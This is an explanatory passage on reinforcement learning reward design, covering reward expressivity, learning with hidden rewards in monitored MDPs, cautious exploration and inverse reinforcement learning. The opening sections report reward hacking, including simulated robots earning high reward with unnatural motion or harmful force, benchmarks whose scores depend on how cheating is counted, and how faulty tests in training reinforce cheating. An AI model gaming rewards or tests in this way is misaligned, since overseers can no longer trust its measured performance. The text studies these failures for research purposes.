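*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports more recent cases from simulated robots. On HumanoidBench, a set of simulated humanoid tasks, 9 of 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward for walking or crawling, but human raters judged all nine unnatural. To check whether the learning algorithm was causing this, the researchers wrote two policies by hand, one that hops facing backward and one that rocks in place. Both earned about as much reward as the nine, so the problem was in the reward.

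In another task, a robot had to scratch a patient's itch. One policy scored well on the reference reward but at one point made the robot press on the simulated arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kg. The policy scored poorly on a separate measure based on human preferences, so anyone who checked that measure could see the problem.

### Faulty tests

Test programs can be wrong too. In July 2026, OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark that uses test programs to grade an AI system's solutions to programming tasks. It judged about 30% of the 731 public tasks to be broken.

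A model's measured performance can also depend on how cheating is scored. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. The result was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, though METR did not consider these figures robust.

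In both cases, the scores were used to evaluate finished models, and neither case shows that a model learned from them. An evaluator who finds such a fault can correct the published score, but if the same test supplies the reward during training, the fault changes what the model learns.

A wrong reward can push a GRPO update in the wrong direction. In the earlier example with scores of 1, 0, 0 and 1, suppose a broken test rejects the first answer even though it is correct. The scores become 0, 0, 0 and 1, the first answer's advantage falls from +1 to −0.58, and the update makes that correct answer less likely. If the only answer that passes does so by cheating, its advantage is +1.73, so training makes cheating more likely. A test that rejects every answer does less harm because it only wastes computation.

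### Human judges

A person can score results that nobody knows how to evaluate with a formula or a test, but every score takes time. The earlier estimate was that accuracy to within 0.05 requires 400 observations per move. The four moves in the three-state example would therefore require 1,600 judgments, or about 13 hours at 30 seconds each. Accuracy to within 0.005 would require 160,000 judgments, or more than 1,300 hours.

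People also can't reliably judge success when it depends on something they can't see. For *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers watched videos of robots and rated whether each task was complete. Their ratings correlated at 0.78 with the benchmark's scores on simple robot-arm tasks, but at only 0.36 on patient-care tasks. The paper suggests the correlation was lower because success in patient care depends on quantities such as contact force. Some of the disagreement may also come from faults in the benchmark's own rewards. The raters agreed with each other fairly well on completion (a correlation of 0.83) but less well on whether the movement looked natural (0.54). These figures are rough because there were only two raters.

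Human scores may not have the form r(s,a). *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) cites research showing that the rewards people give tend to depend on the learner's whole policy. A trainer might praise a beginner for a move and later ignore the same move from an expert. The average of such scores changes as the learner improves, so the learner is estimating a quantity that isn't fixed.

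### Whether a reward can express every goal

Some goals may be impossible to express as a reward, no matter how carefully we choose the numbers. This possibility conflicts with the reward hypothesis. Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, proposed that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number that the learner receives.

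Abel and colleagues describe a simple goal that no reward function of the form r(s,a) can express. An agent on a grid, whose state is its position, must always move in the same direction, but any of the four directions will do. Suppose some reward function made all four of these policies optimal from every square. An optimal policy takes only greedy actions, so all four directions would be greedy in every square. A policy that turns at every step would then also be optimal, even though it violates the goal.

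For some goals, no reward can make every acceptable policy better than every unacceptable one, even if the acceptable policies need not all be optimal. A two-state example in the same paper shows this. In a version with a pump, day and night alternate whatever the agent does, and the pump must run in exactly one of them. A policy's value is the sum of a daytime part and a night-time part, each of which depends only on whether the pump runs then. The two acceptable policies, running the pump only by day and only by night, together contain the same four parts as the two unacceptable ones, running it always and never. Both pairs therefore have the same total value, so the acceptable policies cannot both be better than both of the others.

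Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward for a given environment or shows that none exists. Given a set of acceptable policies, it computes discounted visit counts for them and for the policies that differ from one of them in a single action. It then uses linear programming to look for a reward that ranks the acceptable policies above the others. When they ran it on random goals in small environments, some goals could not be expressed as a reward in nearly every setting they tried.

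*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) objects that defining a goal by the policies that achieve it leaves too small a role for intelligence, since an agent would only have to carry out the policy. The paper defines a goal as a preference among histories (sequences of observations and actions) and proves that a reward can express the goal if and only if the preference satisfies five axioms.

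Four of these are the standard axioms of expected utility. Any two prospects must be comparable, and preferences must not be circular. Mixing the same chance of a third outcome into two options must not change which one is better. If one outcome ranks between two others, some gamble on those two must be exactly as good as the middle one.

The fifth axiom concerns time. If the same step comes before two histories, the difference in worth between them must be multiplied by a factor γ that depends only on that step. The worth u of a history h with a step t placed before it is then

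u(t, h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

This is the same split into a first reward and a discounted remainder that gives the Bellman equation, except that the discount here may vary from step to step.

The goal of always moving in the same direction violates the fifth axiom. Always moving left and always moving right are equally good, so the difference in value between them is zero. If one move to the left is added at the start of both, the first history still meets the goal but the second fails. The difference is now positive, and multiplying zero by any factor can't produce a positive number. As with the guard who alternates between A and C, the designer can repair this by adding information to the state. Here, adding the previous direction allows a penalty for each change of direction to express the goal.

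Other goals conflict with the standard axioms. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a reward can't represent goals whose values are incomparable or have no common measure. Someone who refuses to rank justice against mercy violates the axiom that any two prospects are comparable. Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that this person has not settled on a goal, but designers often start with such aims.

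Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that a single reward can reproduce a ranking based on several rewards only if the ranking comes from a weighted sum of them. Suppose one driving policy scores 10 for speed and 0 for comfort, a second scores 0 for speed and 10 for comfort, and a third scores 4 for both. A designer who judges each policy by its lower score would pick the third, but under any positive weights, one of the other two has a higher weighted sum. Skalse and Abate also prove that a reward, which depends on what the agent does, usually can't express goals about what it could do, such as always being able to return to its starting point.

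These results require the reward to rank all policies correctly, including poor ones. Skalse and Abate defend this requirement by arguing that algorithms often fail to find the best policy in complex environments, so the ranking of the rest matters. They show that a suitable reward always exists if the goal is just one fixed deterministic policy that depends only on the current state. For example, the reward can be 1 for the action the policy prescribes and 0 for any other. But to write that reward, the designer must already know the right action in every state, which is what solving the Bellman equation was supposed to determine.

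## Learning when some rewards are never shown

A designer with a good reward may still be unable to deliver it at every step, such as when the household robot's owner is out. Some transitions in the learner's record then have no reward, and the learning algorithm needs a rule for handling them.

### The monitored MDP

Parisi and colleagues model this situation as a monitored MDP, which combines an ordinary MDP, called the environment, with a monitor that shows or hides the environment's rewards. The monitor has its own states, actions, transition probabilities and reward. For the household robot, the monitor's state could record whether the owner is home, and a monitor action could be to call the owner over. The monitor's reward can be negative, for example to penalize taking up the owner's time, but it can also be positive.

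At each step, the learner observes the states of the environment and the monitor and chooses an action for each. The environment generates a reward rᴱ and the monitor generates a reward rᴹ. The learner always sees rᴹ, but in place of rᴱ it sees the output of the monitor function, which is either a number or ⊥. Its goal is to maximise the discounted sum of rᴱ + rᴹ, including every rᴱ it does not see. Unlike a planner with hidden states, the learner knows its state but may not see rᴱ.

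Events in the environment can change the monitor's state. For example, a robot can make its rewards visible by walking into a room with a sensor. The monitor does not influence rᴱ.

If we combine the two states into a joint state and the two actions into a joint action, we get an ordinary MDP with reward rᴱ + rᴹ. The Bellman optimality equation applies to it unchanged, so an optimal policy exists. The monitor function does not appear in that equation and only affects whether a learner can find the solution.

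### Reading a missing reward as zero

The Q-learning update needs a number, and programmers may be tempted to enter 0 for ⊥. Suppose a learner in the three-state example can choose at each move whether to see the reward, at no cost, and reads ⊥ as 0. Its table has two entries for each move, one with the reward shown and one with it hidden. With γ = 0.9, the entries for B converge to these values:

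| Choice at B | Learned value |
|---|---|
| To A, reward hidden | 9.474 |
| To C, reward hidden | 8.574 |
| To C, reward shown | 7.574 |
| To A, reward shown | −0.526 |

Under the greedy policy, the learner does not observe the −10 on the way to A but does observe the +2 on the way back. The result is the same as if a planner had filled the gap in its reward table with 0. The learner values B at 9.47, but its actual return from B is −43.16, and the best achievable return from B is −0.53.

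The learner may have seen the −10 a hundred times, but those observations changed only the entry for the move with the reward shown. More training does not help, because the table already satisfies the Bellman equation for the numbers the learner entered.

### Five versions of Q-learning

Parisi and colleagues compared five ways of handling ⊥ on a grid of 3×3 cells. The agent starts in the top-left cell and receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. An episode ends at the goal or after 50 steps. There are three tasks:

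- In Simple, all other rewards are 0. The agent can ask to see the reward at a cost of 0.2 per request.
- Penalty adds cells with a reward of −10.
- Button also has penalty cells but no action for asking. The agent switches monitoring on or off by pressing a button in the bottom-right cell, and every step with monitoring on costs 0.2. Monitoring is on or off at random when an episode starts.

The optimal policy reaches the goal without crossing penalty cells or asking to see rewards. In Button, it also switches monitoring off along the way if it was on. The researchers ran each version with 100 random seeds and γ = 0.99. Within 10,000 steps, the versions always converged to policies with these results:

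| Treatment of ⊥ | Simple | Penalty | Button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read it as 0 | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Skip the update | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Two value tables, joint choice | Optimal | Optimal | Fails |
| Two value tables, sequential choice | Optimal | Optimal | Fails |
| Learned reward model | Optimal | Optimal | Optimal |

Treating ⊥ as 0 makes the agent choose to see good rewards and avoid seeing bad ones. In Simple, reaching the goal without seeing the reward appears to earn 0, while asking to see the reward of 1 subtracts 0.2 and leaves 0.8, so the agent asks as it moves to the goal. In Penalty, it walks across the −10 cells without asking. In Button, it switches monitoring on before going to the goal and again fails to avoid the penalty cells. Other fixed values for ⊥ also performed poorly.

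Skipping the update whenever the reward is missing keeps invented numbers out of the table, but the entries for unmonitored actions then never change from their initial values. In Simple and Penalty, the agent learned to ask at every step. In Button, it could reach the goal with monitoring on but moved at random with monitoring off.

The initial values can also cause harm. If all entries in the three-state example start at 0, the entries for moves from B with hidden rewards stay at 0. The move to C with a visible reward has a value of −1 + 0.9 × 1 = −0.1, so the agent prefers a move with a hidden reward and has no basis for choosing between A and C.

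Skipping the update also discards the monitor's reward, which the agent sees. Two of the versions therefore keep separate tables, Qᴱ for the environment's rewards and Qᴹ for the monitor's. The agent updates Qᴱ only when it sees rᴱ, but updates Qᴹ at every step. With joint choice, the agent takes the pair of actions with the largest sum Qᴱ + Qᴹ.

Joint choice fails in the top-left cell of Button when monitoring is on, where the agent keeps walking into the wall. Suppose, for illustration, that the safe route to the goal takes six moves, starting with a move down, and that a direct route across penalty cells takes two. Moving down has a Qᴱ of 0.99⁵ = 0.951. Walking into the wall delays the goal by one step, so its Qᴱ is 0.941. Qᴹ does not include the penalties, so its values are based on the direct route, which ends the episode and the monitor reward of −0.2 per step soonest. Moving down leads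 away from that route and has a Qᴹ of −0.788, compared with −0.594 for walking into the wall. The sums are 0.163 for moving down and 0.347 for the wall, so the agent chooses the wall. The wall has the higher sum because it delays each route by only one step, even though the agent can't follow both.

Sequential choice avoids this conflict by selecting the environment action from Qᴱ first and then the monitor action from Qᴹ. This works when asking is a separate action. In Button, however, the agent has to switch monitoring off by pressing a button, which is an environment action. Pressing it brings the agent no closer to the goal, so an agent that chooses environment actions from Qᴱ never learns to press it and keeps receiving the penalty for monitoring.

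The successful version learns a reward model, a table of the average reward it has seen for each environment state and action. Every update then uses this average plus rᴹ, whether or not the current reward is visible. In the three-state example, once the agent has observed the reward for moving from B to A, it uses −10 for that move whether or not it observes the reward again. Both entries for the move then converge to −8.626, so hiding the penalty no longer helps.

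A learner that uses the reward model still needs to see rewards. Parisi and colleagues compared such a learner with one that always saw the rewards. The one that always saw them found the optimal policy sooner in every task, and up to twice as fast when the rewards were noisy. The gap was larger with more complicated monitors.

### When the reward model is sure to work

Parisi and colleagues prove that Q-learning with a reward model converges to an optimal policy if a finite problem meets three conditions:

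- The agent can reach every joint state from every other.
- For every action in every environment state, the monitor shows the reward in at least some circumstances.
- Any number that the monitor shows is the true reward.

If the agent never stops exploring, these conditions ensure that it sees the true reward of every environment action infinitely often. Its averages of the observed rewards therefore approach r(s,a), and its updates approach those of ordinary Q-learning on the joint MDP, which converges under the usual conditions on exploration and learning rates.

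A reward doesn't have to be visible every time. The owner can be home on only some evenings, as long as the robot can do each chore on one of them. A monitor that clips rewards violates the last condition, that any reward shown is the true one. Parisi and colleagues suggest that this condition may be stricter than necessary, since some changes to the reward leave the optimal policy the same.

### Paying to see a reward

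The proof allows unlimited exploration, but seeing a reward can carry a penalty. Active reinforcement learning studies the case in which the agent can accept a penalty to see the reward. According to Parisi and colleagues, this earlier work assumes that the agent only chooses whether to ask, that the penalty is constant and that every request returns the true reward. In a monitored MDP, requests can fail, and the agent may need to take a sequence of actions before it sees a reward.

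Suppose an agent in B knows three of the four rewards and considers −10 and +10 equally likely for the move to A. If it always goes to A without looking, its return is 62.11 if the reward is +10 and −43.16 if it is −10, or 9.47 on average. If it accepts a penalty to see the reward on the first move, it can switch to C after a single −10, which raises the return in that case to −8.63. The average is then 26.74 minus the penalty, so looking is worthwhile if the penalty is below 17.27.

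Many exploration methods would never give up reward to observe an uncertain one. An optimistic method assumes that each uncertain reward is as high as the evidence allows and relies on bad outcomes to correct that assumption. Here it assumes +10 and goes to A without observing the reward, so it never sees a bad outcome. Another standard method picks a plausible reward function at random and acts optimally for it. This also fails, because an agent that treats either candidate as certain has no reason to give up reward for an observation.

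*Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) therefore separates exploration from the estimated values. Its algorithm, Directed-E², counts how often the agent has tried each joint action in each joint state and treats the least-tried pair as a goal. At step t, it divides log t by the goal's count. If the result is above a threshold, the agent heads for the goal. Otherwise it takes the greedy action. The agent therefore presses a button that carries a penalty from time to time, even when its current estimates don't favor doing so. Because log t keeps growing, but more and more slowly, exploration becomes rarer but never stops.

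### Partial monitoring and its regret classes

The same problem arises in bandit problems, where a learner chooses repeatedly and its actions do not change the situation that follows. In partial monitoring, the learner gets a payoff in each round but sees only a signal that may not reveal it. Researchers measure performance by regret, the gap between the learner's total payoff and what it would have earned by always taking the best single action.

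In 2014, Bartók and colleagues sorted games with finitely many actions and outcomes into four classes by how the best algorithm's worst-case regret grows with the number of rounds T. The last column gives the rate for 10,000 rounds, without constants and logarithmic factors.

| Class | Growth of regret | 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0 | 0 |
| Easy | √T | 100 |
| Hard | T^(2/3) | 464 |
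| Hopeless | T | 10,000 |

An ordinary bandit, which shows the reward of the chosen action, is easy because the learner gets information from actions it might want to take anyway. In a hard game, it has to take suboptimal actions just for their information. If it does so n times, those actions add regret proportional to n, and the remaining error adds about 1/√n in each round. Over T rounds, the total is about n + T/√n, which is smallest when n is proportional to T^(2/3), and the regret then grows at the same rate. The same trade-off arises when each observation of a reward subtracts a fixed amount from the learner's total reward. In a hopeless game, no amount of exploration can identify the best action, so the learner can keep incurring regret in every round.

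Parisi and colleagues call a monitored MDP trivial if its monitor always shows the true reward and adds no reward or penalty of its own. A trivial monitored MDP is equivalent to an ordinary MDP. They know of no earlier work that extends partial monitoring from bandits to sequential decisions.

### Solvable, unsolvable and hopeless problems

When some rewards are never visible, different problems can produce the same observations. Parisi and colleagues call two monitored MDPs indistinguishable if every policy produces the same observations with the same probabilities in both. A problem is solvable if at least one policy is optimal for every problem indistinguishable from it.

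If no such policy exists, the problem is unsolvable. An algorithm that receives the same data in two problems must end with the same policy in both. If the problems have no optimal policy in common, the algorithm fails in at least one of them, however long it runs.

In the three-state example, suppose the monitor never shows the reward for moving from B to A and all rewards lie between −10 and +10. Going to A is optimal if the hidden reward is +10 but not if it is −10, so the problem is unsolvable.

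Now suppose the monitor shows the −10 but hides the reward y for the move from A back to B. A round trip through A is worth −10 + 0.9y. This exceeds the −0.1 for a trip through C only if y is above 11. No allowed value is that high, so going to C is always optimal and the problem is solvable despite the hidden reward. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* uses a stricter rule, under which a problem is unsolvable if even one reward is never visible.

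A problem is hopeless if the agent can't distinguish it from any other problem with the same states, actions, transitions and monitor rewards, as happens when the monitor returns ⊥ at every step. Most practical cases are probably less extreme. Parisi and colleagues describe a grid with a visible reward of 1 at the goal and one cell whose reward is never visible. The agent can't learn whether to cross that cell, but it can learn that reaching the goal is better than collecting only zeros.

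### Planning for the worst case

For unsolvable problems that are not hopeless, Parisi and colleagues propose choosing the policy with the best guaranteed return, meaning the one whose lowest expected return across the indistinguishable problems is highest. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* finds this policy by assigning the lowest possible value to every reward that is never visible and solving the resulting MDP.

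If the reward for moving from B to A is hidden but lies between −10 and +10, the calculation uses −10, and the agent goes to C. This guarantees a return of −0.53, whereas going to A could yield −43.16. If the hidden reward is +10, this cautious policy yields 62.6 less than going to A would.

The choice also depends on the lower limit, which the designer has to supply. If the designer knew the hidden penalty was at most 1, the worst case for the move to A would be −1, and the same method would send the agent to A. Setting the limit too high removes the protection against hidden penalties, and setting it far too low can make the agent avoid every action whose reward it can't observe.

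### Alternating between observing and optimising

A learner does not know at the start which rewards are permanently hidden. If twenty attempts all return ⊥, the reward may be impossible to see, or the monitor may show it only once in a hundred attempts. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* presents Monitored MBIE-EB, an algorithm for this case.

The algorithm estimates the rewards and transition probabilities from counts. To encourage exploration, it adds bonuses of β/√N, where N is the number of relevant observations and β is a constant. For the environment's rewards, N includes only the visits on which the monitor showed a number. If a reward is never visible, N stays at zero and the bonus never shrinks, so an optimistic agent would keep trying to see the reward forever.

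The algorithm therefore assumes the worst possible value for any reward it has not yet seen. But this also discourages the agent from trying actions whose rewards are visible only occasionally, so the algorithm uses two kinds of episodes. In an "optimize" episode, the agent follows the best policy under the worst-case assumption. In an "observe" episode, it ignores the task and pursues an artificial reward for finding rewards it has not seen.

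This artificial reward depends on the chance that another attempt will succeed. After n failed attempts, the algorithm uses 1 − e^(−β/n) as an upper estimate of that chance. With β = 3, the estimate is 0.95 after one failure, 0.26 after ten and 0.03 after a hundred, so the agent gradually gives up on rewards that never appear. In practice, the number of observe episodes grows with the logarithm of the total number of episodes, so their share shrinks over time.

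The paper proves that, with high probability, the agent's policy is within ε of the best worst-case value except during a limited number of steps. Apart from logarithmic factors, this number is on the order of

SAH / (ε³(1 − γ)⁵ρ)

where S and A count the joint states and joint actions, H is the longest possible episode and ρ is the lowest nonzero probability of seeing a reward. A monitor that works 5% of the time therefore raises the bound by a factor of 20 compared with one that always works. A separate result for bandits shows that the dependence on 1/ρ is essentially unavoidable. At γ = 0.99, the factor (1 − γ)⁵ alone multiplies the bound by 10 billion, and the researchers tuned the algorithm's settings by hand for each experiment instead of using the theoretical ones.

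One experiment used a grid called Bottleneck, with a reward of 1 for a treasure chest, 0.1 for gold bars and −10 for a snake. The agent never sees the rewards in some cells. Monitored MBIE-EB learned to avoid these cells and reach the chest, even when the monitor showed rewards only 5% of the time. Giving it an accurate model of the monitor in advance reduced the number of steps by 30% on average. Directed-E² kept visiting the hidden cells because its reward estimates for them started at random values and never changed. According to the paper, low starting estimates would eventually fix this.

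The hidden cells in Bottleneck had a true reward of −10, the same value that the worst-case assumption assigns. The experiment therefore tests whether the algorithm can find the cautious policy, but not how much reward it loses by being cautious when hidden rewards are good. Across 48 benchmarks from earlier work, Monitored MBIE-EB outperformed Directed-E² on 43 and performed about equally well on the other five.

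### Predicting rewards where nobody is watching

Mohammedalamen and Bowling tested whether a neural network's predictions can replace rewards that the agent never sees, using a simulated robot that waters plants.

The robot moves on a 10×10 grid with eight plants. It earns 1 for watering a dry or partly dry plant, −1 for watering a wet one and −0.2 for pouring water on the floor. At each of the 100 steps in an episode, a randomly chosen plant has a 5% chance of drying by one level. The researchers count more than 10²¹ states, far too many for a table, so they trained one network to predict rewards and another to estimate action values.

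When the robot could ask to see a reward for a penalty of 0.2, these networks came close to the best possible return, and the robot soon stopped asking. After about 6 million steps, however, performance with the reward model fell and the robot began asking again. Neural networks did not fix the other two methods. Reading ⊥ as 0 made the robot ask continually, and skipping updates made it ask whenever it watered a plant.

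In the next experiment, the robot saw rewards only in the left half of the room and had no way to request them in the right half. It still learned to water plants properly on both sides. Mohammedalamen and Bowling found that the reward model's average squared error where rewards were hidden was 1.004 ± 0.013 times its error where they were visible, so its predictions were almost equally accurate in both halves.

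Formally, the half-room problem is unsolvable, because an owner who wanted the plants on the right kept dry would produce exactly the same data. The network succeeded because it gave similar predictions for plants that looked alike, and in this room the plants on both sides did need the same care. The result therefore depends on a correct assumption about the hidden rewards, although nobody had to write that assumption down as a rule.

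The same kind of assumption failed when the researchers added cacti to the unmonitored half. Watering a cactus carries a penalty of 1, but the robot never observed it. The input marked a plant as (1, 1, 0) and a cactus as (0, 1, 1), so the network could distinguish them. But it predicted similar rewards for watering either one, and the robot watered cacti about as often as plants.

The error ratio in this experiment was 2.05 billion, but its reported uncertainty is more than 30,000 times as large, so the ratio's size means little. The denominator, which is the error on visible rewards, also approaches zero during training, so even a constant error on the cacti makes the ratio grow without limit. The error on cacti stayed high throughout training while the error on plants fell, which is better evidence than the ratio.

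### Cautious policies for unfamiliar plants

Mohammedalamen and Bowling then tried to make the robot more careful with unfamiliar objects. They placed ordinary plants and cacti in both halves of the room so the robot could learn about them. The unmonitored half also contained new plants whose codes were not in the training data.

One approach trained 500 reward models from different random starting points. These models tend to agree on familiar inputs and disagree on unfamiliar ones. The k-of-N method repeatedly picks N of the models and averages the k lowest predictions. The 10-of-10 version is an ordinary average, while 1-of-10 uses only the lowest of ten predictions.

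Suppose three models predict rewards of −9, −1 and +7 for the move from B to A, whose true reward is hidden. Their average is −1, which is above the threshold of −1.9, so the agent goes to A. If it uses only the lowest prediction, −9, it goes to C. When the models agree, both rules give the same answer, so using the lowest prediction has little effect on familiar moves. A worst-case policy uses the lowest possible reward even when the models agree, with good reason, on a higher one.

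The table gives the average number of times the robot watered each type of plant per episode, over 30 runs.

| Plant | Original reward model | 10-of-10 | 5-of-10 | 1-of-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, monitored half | 3.28 | 4.78 | 4.27 | 4.22 |
| Ordinary, unmonitored half | 4.13 | 5.45 | 4.83 | 4.77 |
| New, code (1, 0, 0) | 4.01 | 1.23 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| New, code (1, 1, 1) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

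With the original reward model, the robot watered the new plant (1, 0, 0) about as often as ordinary ones. Mohammedalamen and Bowling suggest that the network treated it as a "super-plant" because its code is the exact opposite of the cactus code. This explanation fits the other results, in which the robot rarely or never watered new plants whose code shared the final 1 with the cactus. However, the figure of 4.01 is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.81 to 8.02.

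The most cautious policy watered this plant about a fifth as often as the policy from the original reward model. Ordinary averaging over ten models, without any added caution, accounted for 85% of that reduction, lowering the number from 4.01 to 1.23. The experiment measured only how often the robot watered the new plants, so a lower number shows more restraint but not necessarily better care.

Comparing 1-of-10 with 10-of-10 isolates the effect of caution. Caution reduced watering of the new plant by 39%, from 1.23 to 0.75, and watering of ordinary plants by about 12% in both halves of the room.

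## Recovering a reward from behaviour or comparisons

The plant-watering robot saw only some of its rewards, but enough to train a reward model. Someone who watches a skilled driver sees states and actions but no rewards. Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. Usually, the observer knows or can estimate the transition probabilities and assumes that the behaviour is good.

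Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, posed the problem for machine learning. Economists had already worked on it under the name dynamic discrete choice. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, lists typical cases in which the data contain choices but no rewards: economists watch workers choose between job offers, marketing analysts watch customers redeem coupons, and health researchers watch doctors choose treatments.

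### One inequality for four rewards

Suppose an observer of the three-state example sees an agent that always goes from B to C. The observer knows the possible moves and the discount factor of 0.9, but none of the four rewards. Write r(B,A) for the reward for moving from B to A, and likewise for the other moves. Both round trips return to B after two steps, so whatever follows them is worth the same. Going to C is therefore optimal exactly when

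r(B,A) + 0.9 r(A,B) ≤ r(B,C) + 0.9 r(C,B)

The original rewards satisfy this inequality, since −8.2 is less than −0.1. A table of zeros also satisfies it, because 0 ≤ 0, and so does a table with a reward of 7 for every move. For any table that makes the two sides unequal, exactly one of the table and its negative satisfies the inequality. Watching this agent forever therefore rules out only half of all possible reward tables.

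Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, call this problem degeneracy and characterise all the rewards that make a given policy optimal. In their setting the reward R(s) depends only on the state. Label the policy's action in each state a₁, let P₁ be the table of transition probabilities under a₁, and let P_a be the corresponding table for another action a. The policy is optimal exactly when

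(P₁ − P_a)(I − γP₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

in every state and for every other action a. The proof in Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, starts from the Bellman equation. All actions in a state earn the same R(s), so a₁ is greedy exactly when it leads to next states with at least as high an average value as any other action does. Those values are (I − γP₁)⁻¹R, the matrix formula for a fixed policy. If the example had state rewards, the condition would reduce to R(A) ≤ R(C), with no restriction on R(B).

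These inequalities are linear in the rewards, so a linear program can search the solutions. Among them, Ng and Russell choose the one that most clearly separates the observed policy from the alternatives. Their program maximises the gap between the action value of the observed action and that of the next-best action, summed over states. The program must limit the size of the rewards, because doubling every reward doubles the gap.

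In the four-move example, with rewards limited to between −10 and +10, this rule assigns +10 to both moves between B and C and −10 to both moves between B and A. The gap at B is then 38, compared with 8.1 under the original rewards. The rule gets the sign wrong for the move from B to C, whose original reward is −1, and for the move from A to B, whose original reward is +2.

Ng and Russell also subtract a penalty of λ times the sum of the absolute rewards, which favours rewards that are zero in most states, as The Gradient explains. In the example, a λ between 0.9 and 1 removes the rewards for the two return moves and keeps ±10 for the two moves out of B. A λ above 1 removes the ±10 rewards as well, leaving the table of zeros again. The observed behaviour is the same in all these cases, so the choice among the answers depends only on the heuristic.

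### Potential-based shaping

Some of this ambiguity is harmless because it never affects which policy is best. For example, doubling all the rewards leaves the best policy unchanged. So does potential-based shaping, which assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every transition from s to s′.

To see why the optimal policy stays the same, follow the added terms along a path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

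[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and the same happens at every later step. After n steps, only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains. If the potentials are bounded, γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero as n grows, so the total is −Φ(s₀). This total depends only on the starting state, so every policy's return from s₀ changes by the same amount and the ranking of policies does not change.

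In the example, give C a potential of 10 and the other states a potential of 0. The move from B to C gains 0.9 × 10 = 9, so its reward rises from −1 to 8. The move from C back to B loses 10, so its reward falls from 1 to −9. The round trip is worth 8 + 0.9 × (−9) = −0.1, as before.

A designer who wants to encourage visits to C might add the bonus of 9 but omit the deduction for leaving. In the variant where the penalty for moving from B to A is 1, the best policy goes to A, because that round trip is worth 0.8. Adding the bonus without the deduction raises the value of the trip through C to 8.9, so the best policy goes to C instead. The shaped reward, which includes the deduction, does not change the best policy.

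Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, also prove that shaping is the only change to the reward, apart from multiplying it by a positive number, that preserves the optimal policy in every problem. Any other change can lead to a suboptimal policy unless the designer knows more about the transitions and rewards. Raising the penalty in the example from 10 to 300 is not shaping, and it leaves the policy unchanged only because of the other numbers in that problem.

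Shaping can still affect how quickly an agent learns. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that shaping rewards produce the same updates as adding the potentials to the learner's initial action values. For example, when a Q-learner with a learning rate of 0.5 moves from B to C with shaping and a table of zeros, its target is 8 and its entry for that move rises by 4. Without shaping, but with an initial value of 10 at C, the target is −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, so the entry also rises by 4. A potential therefore acts as an initial estimate of values and adds nothing to the definition of the task.

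### The soft Bellman equation

An observer who assumes perfect behaviour has to discard the model as soon as the agent makes one bad move. Most current methods assume instead that better actions are only more probable. The agent chooses each action with probability

π(a | s) = exp Q(s,a) / Σ exp Q(s,b)

where the sum runs over all actions b. The action values satisfy the soft Bellman equation:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), with V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,a)

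The logarithm of the summed exponentials replaces the maximum. It is never below the maximum and exceeds it by at most the logarithm of the number of actions (0.69 for two actions). Kang proves that the right-hand side of the equation is still a contraction with factor γ, so each reward function gives exactly one table of soft values and one policy.

Economists and machine learning researchers derived this equation from different assumptions. In the economists' version, the agent receives a random extra payoff for each action, which the agent sees before choosing but the observer never sees. If these payoffs follow a Gumbel distribution, a standard distribution for extreme values, the choice probabilities have the form above. In the machine learning version, the agent earns a bonus for the entropy of its policy, which measures how evenly it spreads its choices. Kang proves that, with matching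 scales, both versions predict the same behaviour, so an observer cannot distinguish them from any record of states and actions.

With the original rewards, the two action values at B differ by 8.1, as they do in the ordinary Bellman equation. Under the soft model, the agent therefore goes to C with probability 1/(1 + e^(−8.1)) = 0.9997 and to A about three times in 10,000. If the rewards are all zero, it goes to each equally often. Behaviour that clearly favours C rules out the all-zero rewards, which the inequality allows.

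When an agent chooses partly at random, the size of the rewards also matters, since doubling them makes its choices more consistent. An observer can't separate the scale of the rewards from the randomness of the choices. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) therefore follows the usual convention of fixing the amount of randomness and measuring rewards relative to it.

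### What behaviour identifies

Taking the logarithm of the choice probability gives log π(a | s) = Q(s,a) − V(s). Substituting the soft Bellman equation for Q(s,a) and rearranging gives the reward:

r(s,a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

Here E is the average over next states. An observer can estimate π from the choices and the average from the transitions, but never sees V. It turns out that any bounded function ν can take its place:

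r(s,a) = log π(a | s) + ν(s) − γE[ν(s′)]

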